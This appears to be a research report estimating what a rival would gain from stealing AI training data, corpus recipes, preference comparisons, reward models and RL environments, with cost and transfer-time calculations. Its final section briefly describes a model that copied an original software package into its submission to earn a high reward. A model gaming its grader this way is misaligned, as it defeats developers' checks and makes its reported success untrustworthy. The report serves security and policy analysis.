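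The two findings conflict less than they appear to. *On the Origin* covers the years in which the transformer replaced the LSTM, and it measures how well a model predicts text, which is less likely to reveal the benefit of better-chosen training pages. The experiment on Patel's website starts in 2019, when transformers were already available, and tests models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Both used far less compute than a frontier model. *On the Origin* extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³, while the other experiment stopped at about a nine-hundredth of the compute in DatologyAI's baseline run. Epoch AI concludes that both explanations matter and that neither fully fits the numbers.

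The gap between two developers today matters more to a thief than this history does. Any rival can read how to build a transformer, but many developers publish only a rough description of their data. Data therefore probably accounts for a larger share of a developer's lead over a well-informed follower than of progress since 2012, although leading developers also keep some design improvements secret.

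Data quality may also matter less as models grow. The experimenters on Patel's website suspect that a large model has enough spare capacity to train on mediocre text without much harm, and that filtering too hard forces the developer to repeat the remaining text. DatologyAI's results don't show such a decline. Its data's lead over Nemotron-CC's synthetic text was 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. But 8 billion parameters is small, and no public experiment of this kind settles what happens in frontier models.

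### Sixty terabytes or ten pages

Stealing the files takes time. Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens and each takes about 4 bytes, roughly the length of an English token in plain text. The whole is then

15 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes,

and at a steady 1 gigabit per second, copying it would take

(60 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 480,000 seconds, or about five and a half days.

That is fifteen times as much data as Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic would have most of a week to notice the transfer. Compression would shorten that time. The DataComp-LM project's raw pool of web text fits 240 trillion tokens into 370 terabytes, or about 1.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the corpus would shrink to 23 terabytes and take just over two days to transfer.

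A thief could also take only the best documents. The highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC has only 1.1 trillion tokens, and a selection of that size would take about ten hours to transfer uncompressed, or under four compressed. If a developer stores documents with their quality scores, as Reflection did for Beam, the thief could use the scores to choose which ones to take.

The recipe is a different kind of target because it is so small. Ten pages of plain text take up about 30 kilobytes, a two-billionth of the size of the corpus.

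For many rivals, the recipe for building a corpus would still be more useful than the files. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of models, describes how the team rebuilt the FineWeb-Edu corpus by following its published procedure. The team objected to restrictions connected with the Llama model that had labelled the original pages, so it used a different labelling model and kept everything else the same, including the prompt and the roughly 450,000 sample pages. The published procedure was enough because the raw pages were public.

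A recipe also stays useful longer than a corpus, because its owner can apply it to next year's crawl. The LLM-jp team changed corpora partway through pretraining as new text and better processing became available. A thief with only the old files could not have made the same change.

A thief would mostly save the effort of finding a recipe that works. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to choose theirs, which took an estimated 80,000 H100-hours. Running the finished FineWeb-Edu classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours. They also devised 16 candidate filters and kept three. A thief who copied only the final recipe would start with those three, and one who also took the test results would know which 13 to skip.

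At $2 an hour, 80,000 H100-hours cost only $160,000, but tests on larger models cost far more. In the DataComp-LM project, the smallest test run takes 26 H100-hours and the largest 7,300. Li and colleagues found that the project's small runs ranked corpora in nearly the same order as larger ones, which would make a good recipe fairly cheap to find. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) disagrees, at least about reasoning. It argues that smaller models miss subtleties and make repeated text look better than it is, so its developer tests data on a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. If that is right, a recipe tested at large scale is worth much more than one from small experiments.

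On the other hand, the search is becoming easier to automate. The AI-designed strategy in *Data Darwinism Part II* beat DCLM, a corpus that a large team of specialists developed through 416 experiments. A rival with enough compute can increasingly have an AI system run such experiments, and each improvement in this automation makes a stolen recipe less valuable.

### The case that the gain is small

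Open corpora have already matched the private data of at least one large company. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model of the same size on as many tokens from an unpublished corpus. Su and colleagues' model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama, and averaged 64.7 across ten tests, compared with 64.2. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also used the best part of Nemotron-CC for most of its 1.2 trillion tokens, because it gave the strongest results of any public corpus of about that size.

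The Olmo team has released both the finished Dolma 3 mixture of about 6 trillion tokens and the 9-trillion-token pool it came from, along with the code. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size with about a sixth of the training tokens, although later training stages account for part of this result. A rival can also buy curation. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Arcee had DatologyAI prepare a mixture of 20 trillion tokens.

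These facts apply to a startup or university that trains small models on about a trillion tokens. The best part of Nemotron-CC is large enough for that. A stolen corpus would have to be much better to be worth the legal risk, and the thief could not afford to train on most of the stolen corpus's 15 trillion tokens.

### The case that the gain is large

Long training runs, however, use up open text. Su and colleagues report that about 80% of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM consists of near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 0.2 trillion distinct tokens in the first and 1 trillion in the second. A 15-trillion-token run on DCLM alone would go through the same text about fifteen times, and earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original text, which is far more, but still less than a third of the 13.7 trillion in Beam's corpus.

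A rival can get only limited extra value from rewriting text it already has. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured the value of repeated and paraphrased tokens relative to fresh ones in models of up to 600 million parameters. That value depended on model size and fell as the amount of derived text grew. Text that a rival has never seen is therefore hard to replace. A private corpus may contain licensed archives, internal documents or scanned material that no crawl would find, and even public sources can take a lot of work to collect. The Olmo team crawled 238 million academic PDFs and kept 108 million after transcription and filtering.

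The synthetic portion can also be large. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's mixture. The computing alone might not cost much. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, and *BeyondWeb* found little benefit from using models larger than 3 billion parameters to rewrite text. Generating 8 trillion tokens with a model of that size would take 4.8 × 10²² operations, or about 31,000 H100-hours at the DataComp-LM rate. The actual cost would be several times higher, because generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does and the model must also read the originals, but it would still be small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

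The harder part of making synthetic training data is finding out what to generate. *BeyondWeb* reports that having a model continue existing web pages did little better than repeating those pages, while text written to fill gaps in the web's coverage helped much more. A thief who copied the finished text would not have to repeat the failed attempts.

Synthetic text can also provide some of the benefits of later training stages. In *It's All Training* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model trained on a fully synthetic corpus scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. The synthetic corpus included instructions and answers in the required format, and the other two models needed extra training before they could answer at all. The gap therefore overstates how much better the synthetic text was as a source of knowledge,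 but a thief's model trained on that text would also learn to follow instructions and answer in the required format.

A rival with plenty of compute but little experience with data, such as a newly funded laboratory or a state-backed programme, would gain the most. It could train on all 15 trillion tokens and would save months of testing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying a leader's innovations mainly helps a laboratory with less compute to catch up, not to overtake, but this limit does not apply to a thief with more compute than its victim.

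An established frontier developer falls somewhere in between. It has its own crawl and recipe, and most of a competitor's web text would duplicate what it already holds. It would look for the few sources it lacks and for the test results behind the competitor's choices. Even a small improvement would be worth having, since a 5% saving on the roughly 24,600 processor-weeks in Beam's pretraining is about 1,200 processor-weeks. To get that saving, the developer would probably need only the recipe and perhaps a few terabytes of unusual text.

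## What would a rival gain from stolen preference data and expert demonstrations?

Preference data and expert demonstrations take up far less space than a pretraining corpus and cost far more per word, because people write or judge them one at a time. Their value to a thief depends partly on the thief's own model. A good demonstration can be used to train almost any model, but a comparison of answers is most useful for training the model that produced them.

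### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, *r*. To train it on comparisons, developers usually assume that the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one of them. This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B), then

*P*(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

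Suppose a half-trained reward model gives 2.0 to the first program in the JavaScript record from HelpSteer3 and 0.5 to the second. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that annotators prefer the first program is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.223), or about 82%. The training software then calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotators' actual choice. They preferred the first program, so the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, and the correction to the model is small. If they had preferred the second, the loss would have been −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and the correction much larger.

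*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loss for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta later added a margin to the loss, so that an answer marked "significantly better" had to win by a wider gap than one marked "slightly better". A thief could do the same with the full records, but not with only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

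Direct preference optimisation trains the main model without a reward model. It teaches the main model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than a frozen copy of the starting model does.

### What the data costs

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. A year later, Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that the comparisons cost $8 million, or about $5.60 each.

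A rival that stole preference data would avoid the cost and delays of buying it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated for 2026) puts the price of one human preference at between $1 and more than $10. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and a developer that wants maths or coding specialists has to book them weeks ahead. Teams also expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

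Mercor paid experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, according to figures Fortune (2026) took from the company's website in January 2026. Posted rates ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor now gives an average of $90 an hour and daily payments of more than $4 million. The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates that a few people earn far more. Most earn less, and Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, gives a US average of $31 an hour for AI trainers of all kinds.

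Contractors' pay makes up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to the investment research company Sacra, so a developer pays roughly $130 to $150 for an hour of work that earns the specialist $90. If a specialist needs two hours to write a worked solution, 1,000 solutions cost the developer about $260,000 to $300,000. A thief would save roughly that much by stealing them, unless the thief could get equally good solutions from a model.

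### Eighty seconds

Suppose a developer holds a million comparisons, and each takes up 10 kilobytes with its conversation, both answers and the annotators' notes. The whole collection is then

10⁶ × 10⁴ bytes = 10 gigabytes,

and at 1 gigabit per second, copying it would take

(10 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 80 seconds.

Real records may be smaller. The figures for Llama 2 imply that a conversation and two answers take up about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 4 kilobytes of text. Demonstration sets vary more in size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about 10 million tokens for Alpaca, an early public set, and about 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a recent set of long reasoning examples. At 4 bytes per token, these sets are 40 megabytes and 40 gigabytes. Copying the larger one would take just over five minutes.

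The small size of this data makes it easier to steal. An alarm that would detect the theft of a whole pretraining corpus would probably miss 10 gigabytes. That amount also fits on a cheap memory stick. Even if the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, sending it over the network would take little more than two hours.

### What a thousand examples can do

A thief may not need the whole collection. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) improved a model's mathematical reasoning with only 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write its reasoning and an answer for each. To select the 1,000, they removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two smaller models could solve, then sampled across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning.

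Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on the resulting 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. That is about seven processor-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. Training raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The score reached 17 when the researchers made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. The researchers found that only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers were correct, so the model must have learned mainly from the reasoning in the examples.

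When 1,000 examples are enough to bring out strong reasoning, the usual explanation is that the model must have acquired the ability in pretraining, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues. If so, a thief with a weak pretrained model would gain much less from the same examples than a thief with a strong one.

Later experiments found clear limits. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues sorted problems from the same competition by difficulty and trained the same Qwen model on varying numbers of worked solutions from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. About 500 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy on medium problems from around 10% to 90%, but models trained on so few examples reached only about 25% on hard problems. Far larger sets raised accuracy on hard problems with diminishing returns, until it levelled off at about 65%. No model they tested solved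 the hardest problems. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which covers a wider range of subjects, reports continued gains as the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 500,000.

The results also differ on how much careful selection helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 1,000 randomly chosen examples did much worse than their own selection, while Sun and colleagues found a difference of only about one percentage point between specially chosen and random sets. One possible reason is that even Sun and colleagues' random sets were good, because they contained only correct solutions from DeepSeek R1, which worked better than Gemini's in their tests. The test had only 30 problems, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

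The first thousand good examples are worth the most to a thief, but they are also the easiest to get without stealing, since both teams used a model to write theirs. A much larger private collection could still help, especially on hard problems.

### Why comparisons age

An annotator who compares two answers judges only which is better, so the chosen answer may be excellent or just less bad than the other. When a developer improves its model, or a rival trains a different one, the new model makes different mistakes, and the old comparisons may no longer cover the choices it has to learn. For instance, a model that no longer invents references learns almost nothing from thousands of comparisons in which the worse answer invented one. Researchers call preference data "on-policy" if the answers came from the model in training or a closely related one, and "off-policy" otherwise.

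Meta collected new comparisons of answers from the latest versions of Llama 2 every week, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. But Meta also mixed in public comparisons of other models' answers and saw no harm from them.

Experiments on reuse give mixed results:

- In *CroCo* (2026), comparisons of answers from a model with 3 billion parameters improved a different, 9-billion-parameter model by at most 1.7 points, and often by nothing. Comparisons of the larger model's own answers worked much better.
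- *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports the opposite for a Mistral model that had only been through pretraining. It learned more from comparisons of a much stronger model's answers than from comparisons of its own. Two models that had already learned to follow instructions did better with their own.
- *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy data helps mainly where an answer is right or wrong, as in maths, and makes little difference to open-ended work such as creative writing.

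If these results hold for larger models, a newcomer with a freshly pretrained model could use stolen comparisons almost unchanged. An established rival, whose model already follows instructions well, would gain less from them, and the gains would mostly be in matters of taste.

A rival can reuse both the prompts and the chosen answers in stolen preference data. It can have its own model answer the prompts, then pay people, or use another model, to compare the new answers. It can also train its model to imitate the chosen answers, treating them as demonstrations. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used the chosen answers this way in the first stage of training with every preference dataset they tested. The value of demonstrations doesn't depend on the learner's own mistakes in the way that the value of comparisons does, because the model imitates the text. Gemini's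 reasoning could therefore be used to teach a Qwen model.

### The reward model as a stolen asset

A reward model trained on all these preference judgements is a single file that can score new answers, including those from a thief's own model. The file may be no smaller than the data, since 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, but it is ready to use.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests how well reward models work on another developer's model. The researchers used each of 17 reward models separately to train Tulu, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. Tulu began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu without further training. The table leaves out three reward models they had deliberately made bad.

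| Starting point of the reward model | Comparisons used to train it | Accuracy benchmark | Tulu after reinforcement learning | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu's own, with or without another set | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu | Only the other set | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu's own, with or without the other set | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

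The reward models built on Llama were the most accurate on the benchmark but improved Tulu the least. This happened even though Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained base, so a reward model stolen from an unrelated developer might do worse still. Comparisons seem to transfer better than the finished reward model, and *RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model instead of the model itself. Training a reward model of this size took 64 processor-hours for one pass through the data, or about $130 at $2 an hour, so a thief who has the comparisons hardly needs the owner's reward model.

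A thief could use a stolen reward model without the comparisons it was trained on. The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking from 16 answers, and a thief could train its own model on the answers they picked. Meta used this method, called rejection sampling, for most versions of Llama 2.

Meta also built its reward models from copies of the Llama 2 chat model, replacing only the part that outputs words with one that outputs a score. Further training then changed the weights, but a reward model made this way still contains much of what the chat model learned, so stealing it comes close to stealing the chat model's weights.

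### What else the files reveal

Instructions to annotators are often long and cover many awkward cases, with rules about which goal comes first. OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A competitor who read both sets of instructions would have learned that OpenAI expected these goals to conflict and had not yet settled how to train for all of them. Some instructions reveal much less. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's researchers, in work published in 2022, mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

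Keeping the instructions secret does little good if the comparisons leak, because a thief can use the comparisons to infer the instructions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles, then checks how well those principles reproduce the original choices. A reward model also reveals some of this information. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracted thousands of internal features from one and used another model to describe them. One feature associated with higher scores responded to text about privacy and respectful communication.

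The records also document the model's failures. For InstructGPT, annotators marked whether an answer invented facts, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. Anyone with such labels can count the failures by subject and see where the developer is struggling. In the safety comparisons for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe in 35% of cases and one was unsafe in another 18%. A thief with those records would have had many prompts that had produced unsafe answers during development, and some of those prompts might still have worked on the released model. Such a collection could be more useful to someone planning to misuse the model than to a rival developer.

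The thief also needs to know which judgements to trust. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed only about 73% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Codes that show which annotator made each judgement, and notes on rejected batches, are therefore valuable to the thief. A cleaned dataset from the developer would usually be worth more than the vendor's raw files.

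### Cheap AI judgements and published constitutions

A rival can now get comparisons without human annotators. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers against principles from a written constitution, and its choices serve as preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of an AI judgement at under one cent. Anthropic publishes the constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. A rival could borrow from these documents to write its own principles, then apply them to its model's latest answers, which would also avoid the ageing problem.

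Banerjee and colleagues compared the benefit of spending the same money on human and AI-generated preference data. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and an AI-generated one about one cent. They then trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On general helpfulness, most of the gains from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3 barely helped at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, two of the three models overtook the best result from AI data. On summarising text, human data did not catch up with AI data at any budget tested.

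A thief pays for neither human nor AI preference data, so how much a model keeps improving with more of each matters more than what the data cost. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, human data was still improving the models at 10,000 comparisons, while AI data had stopped helping. A stolen collection of a million would be a hundred times larger. Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were also still gaining accuracy after more than a million comparisons, which suggests that a big human dataset could take a model past what cheap AI judgements achieve. However, Banerjee and colleagues generated their AI data with a small model, and a rival with a stronger one might do better. Human data can also do harm, as the comparisons they took from Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training.

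Frontier developers still treat human preference data as an important advantage, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even though academic experiments often find AI judgements about as good. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but repeat the same biases. Spending on human work is growing. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. But that money also pays for grading and other work, and developers are buying fresh judgements for their current models, so an old collection made for someone else's model could be worth much less.

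The published documents more clearly reduce the value of secret instructions, because a rival can now learn the broad priorities behind Claude or ChatGPT without stealing anything. But the documents don't show how a developer turns those priorities into instructions for annotators, or which rules failed and needed rewriting, so detailed instructions still have some value.

Human demonstrations have lost much of their value for ordinary requests, because strong models now write better answers than most people can produce in quantity. Few rivals would need to steal them. Demonstrations are still valuable for problems at the edge of what models can do, where a specialist's solution may have no substitute. A few hundred megabytes of such solutions could be worth more to a leading rival than a million old preference comparisons, at least until the rival can use a model that solves the same problems.

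## What would a rival gain from stolen environments and graders?

Developers also pay a lot for reinforcement-learning tasks, and a thief would avoid that expense. But training on the tasks takes computing power, which can cost more than the tasks did.

### What developers pay

Vendors and their customers usually keep prices confidential, so most public figures are second-hand. The fullest set comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, gives the price of a website copy. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports what a Paris vendor pays companies for the emails, chats and project files it uses to build simulated offices. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes from May 2026, repeats a much higher figure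 for single environments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000, according to one interviewee |
| Single environment at a leading lab | Over $1 million, from an unnamed source |
| Licence to use one company's records | $50,000 to $1 million |
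| Exclusive rights to a task or environment | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price, according to two founders |

To build a simulated office, Ooak has to pay a licence fee, then remove personal details, give each person the same substitute name in every tool, and link the scattered records so that a model can follow a decision from an email to a project ticket. A thief who took the finished environment would avoid both the fee and the work.

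Total spending has grown quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one vendor plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months just on company data for training agents. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a nine-person startup whose environments for financial work bring in annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, or very roughly $50 million. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, counts four of the top five closed-source US labs as customers. If those four provided all the revenue, they would each be paying about $12 million a year on average.

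These sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026.

### The compute behind each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a developer spends on one task. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which builds and sells RL environments, and they use the estimate to argue that developers should pay more per task. Their calculation is:

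500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per task in one training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

The 64 attempts come from the training of DeepSeek R1. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. The essay treats this price as the income a developer gives up by using its processors for training. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. In the company's experience, logs of frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and Erdil and colleagues expected a fivefold increase within a year. With 100,000 tokens, the lifetime figure falls from $2,400 to $480.

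Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to buy a cheap, poor task and then spend $2,400 of compute on it. They predicted that leading labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. A few months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still below that, though the prediction had until August 2026 to come true.

The retail price of tokens probably overstates the cost for many developers. A company without enough processors to serve all its customers loses income when it trains, but a state-backed laboratory with few customers pays only for the machines. Reflection's figures for Beam give a rough idea of that lower cost. The main reinforcement-learning run used about 42,000 processor-weeks, or 7 million processor-hours, for over 100 million attempts, or about four minutes of one processor per attempt. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, an attempt cost about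 $0.35, less than a twentieth of Mechanize's figure. Part of the difference may be that Beam's attempts were much shorter than 500,000 tokens. If the run used the whole pool of nearly one million tasks, it made about 100 attempts at each, at a cost of about $35 per task.

### Ten thousand stolen tasks

Suppose a thief copies 10,000 tasks with their environments and graders. At the usual prices, the thief avoids purchases of

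10,000 × $200 = $2 million to 10,000 × $2,000 = $20 million.

A rival that stole these tasks would still spend 10,000 × $480 = $4.8 million on compute for one training run, by Mechanize's estimate. Buying the cheapest tasks would bring the total to $6.8 million, so theft would cut the rival's costs by 29%. At $2,000 per task, theft would cut the total from $24.8 million to $4.8 million, or by 81%.

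The result depends heavily on assumptions about the number of attempts per task and the number of tokens per attempt. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a vendor's guide to training on its tasks, used 16 attempts per task instead of 64, with logs of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Harder tasks could need millions of tokens per attempt.

| Assumptions for one run, unless stated | Compute for 10,000 tasks | Share of total cost saved, at $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
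|---|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts, 500,000 tokens, $15 per million | $4.8 million | 29% | 81% |
| The same, over five runs | $24 million | 8% | 45% |
| 64 attempts, 100,000 tokens, $15 per million | $960,000 | 68% | 95% |
| 16 attempts, 100,000 tokens, $15 per million | $240,000 | 89% | 99% |
| 64 attempts, 2 million tokens, $15 per million | $19.2 million | 9% | 51% |
| Beam's rough cost of $35 per task | $350,000 | 85% | 98% |

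When tasks are short and training is efficient, nearly all the cost is in the tasks, so stealing them saves nearly all of it. When tasks are very long, a thief without a large computing budget gains little from stealing them. Stealing the tasks saves $2 million to $20 million in every row, which is modest for a frontier developer but very large for a university or startup.

Market prices can also overstate how much a thief saves. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the public code site GitHub. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million, but software can do most of the extraction. A thief who stole ordinary bug-fixing tasks would therefore save much less than their list price. Office tasks with expert-written graders are harder to replace.

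Some of the stolen tasks will also be too hard for the thief's model to learn from. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted *p* to be at least 2–3%. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success, and a group of 16 has a 28% chance. If a thief's weaker model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts have a 6% chance. Such a thief would learn something from about 600 of the 10,000 tasks, and on Mechanize's figures would pay roughly $7,700 of compute for each of them. It could cut the waste by testing a few attempts first and shelving the hopeless tasks until its model improved.

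A rival that is far behind might gain more from a lab's discarded tasks than from its current ones. One interviewee said a lab might drop a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time. A weaker model might succeed 20% of the time on the same task, which is a good level for learning. Labs have little reason to guard retired tasks closely, and a rival could train on them for months.

### How much better the thief's model might get

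Several vendors have published experiments that show how much training on their tasks improves a model. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task was set in a simulated company with dozens of documents, a chat server and an email server. After training, the model solved 27.29% of 480 separate tasks of the same kind in one attempt, up from 16.11%. At the usual prices, 1,928 tasks would cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million.

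Most of the gain remained when Mercor replaced the software the model had used in training with a different set of tools, and the model also improved on a test of command-line work. Mercor tried several changes to the training method on a smaller model. The best one added 3.9 points, while training as a whole added 10 to 12 points to each model. Mercor concluded that the data had mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

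Surge AI reports a similar improvement in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026). The company built a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. A single pass through its training tasks raised the open model GLM 4.6's score on unseen tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%, and the model also improved on other companies' tests. In another case study, Surge AI trained a Qwen model on documents, spreadsheets and office planning, with no coding tasks, and the model got better at software engineering.

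Tasks still help most with work that resembles them, so a rival that wanted a better banking assistant would gain most from stealing banking tasks. After Surge AI trained a model of the same size on tool-use environments, the model gained 17.3 percentage points on unseen tasks from the same collection but only 3.5 to 9.6 points on three outside tests.

All these experiments come from companies that sell tasks, and the published results do not compare the vendor's tasks with an equal number of free ones. The experiments also started with open models that had a lot of room to improve. They are good evidence that a follower can gain about ten points from a few thousand well-made tasks, but much weaker evidence of what a frontier developer that already owns a million tasks would gain.

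Mercor released the training script, the trained weights and the logs of its tests, but not the 1,928 tasks, which suggests that it considers the tasks the scarce part. Anyone who stole the tasks could download the software for training on them.

### Is the exclusivity premium a price for secrecy?

The premium buyers pay for exclusive rights looks like a market price for confidentiality. Suppose 10,000 tasks cost $500 each without exclusivity, or $5 million in total. At 4.5 times that price, exclusive rights would cost $22.5 million, a premium of $17.5 million.

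But the seller's lost sales could explain the whole premium. A vendor that expects to sell the same tasks to four or five labs at $5 million each would have to charge a single buyer about $20 million to $25 million for exclusivity, even if that buyer had nothing to fear from its rivals. Halluminate has four customers among the top five labs, which suggests that a good vendor can realistically expect four or five sales.

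Buyers' decisions give some information about the value of secrecy. A developer that pays the extra $17.5 million for exclusive rights must think they are worth at least that much to it, and one that declines must think they are worth less. The loss from a leak could therefore be far above the premium for one buyer and close to zero for another. Some buyers may also want exclusivity for reasons besides secrecy, such as securing the time of a vendor that has fewer than 20 employees and cannot serve many labs at once.

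The buyer's loss from a theft would depend on how many rivals got the tasks. On the simple assumption that four rivals mattered equally, if one stole the tasks and kept them to itself, the buyer would keep its advantage over the other three and lose about $4.4 million of the $17.5 million. If the thief published the tasks, the buyer would lose the full amount.

Exclusive rights don't fully keep a design from competitors. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments (*Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, 2026). A vendor's engineers also remember what they learned on the last project. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises the vendor on building environments. They think Anthropic wants many competing vendors so that environments become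 a cheap commodity. If they are right, Anthropic accepts that some of its know-how will reach other labs in order to pay less for environments.

The protection also loses value over time. Wu told Shao that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to frontier models, which means becoming 2.8 to 4 times as complex each year. Wu's company profits when labs replace their environments often, but the interviewees' practice of dropping tasks that have become easy also suggests that environments lose their value.

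Simulated websites and applications stay useful longer. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that a lab reuses for later models, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A copy of a spreadsheet program stays useful as long as someone can write harder tasks for it. A thief who took the program and its tasks could write new tasks once the stolen ones were no longer useful.

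### Why graders are the hard part

A grader must accept good work and reject bad work, including kinds of bad work its makers didn't foresee, because models in training try any available way to get a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to recreate a software package but copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. A faulty grader therefore wastes compute and teaches the model to cheat.

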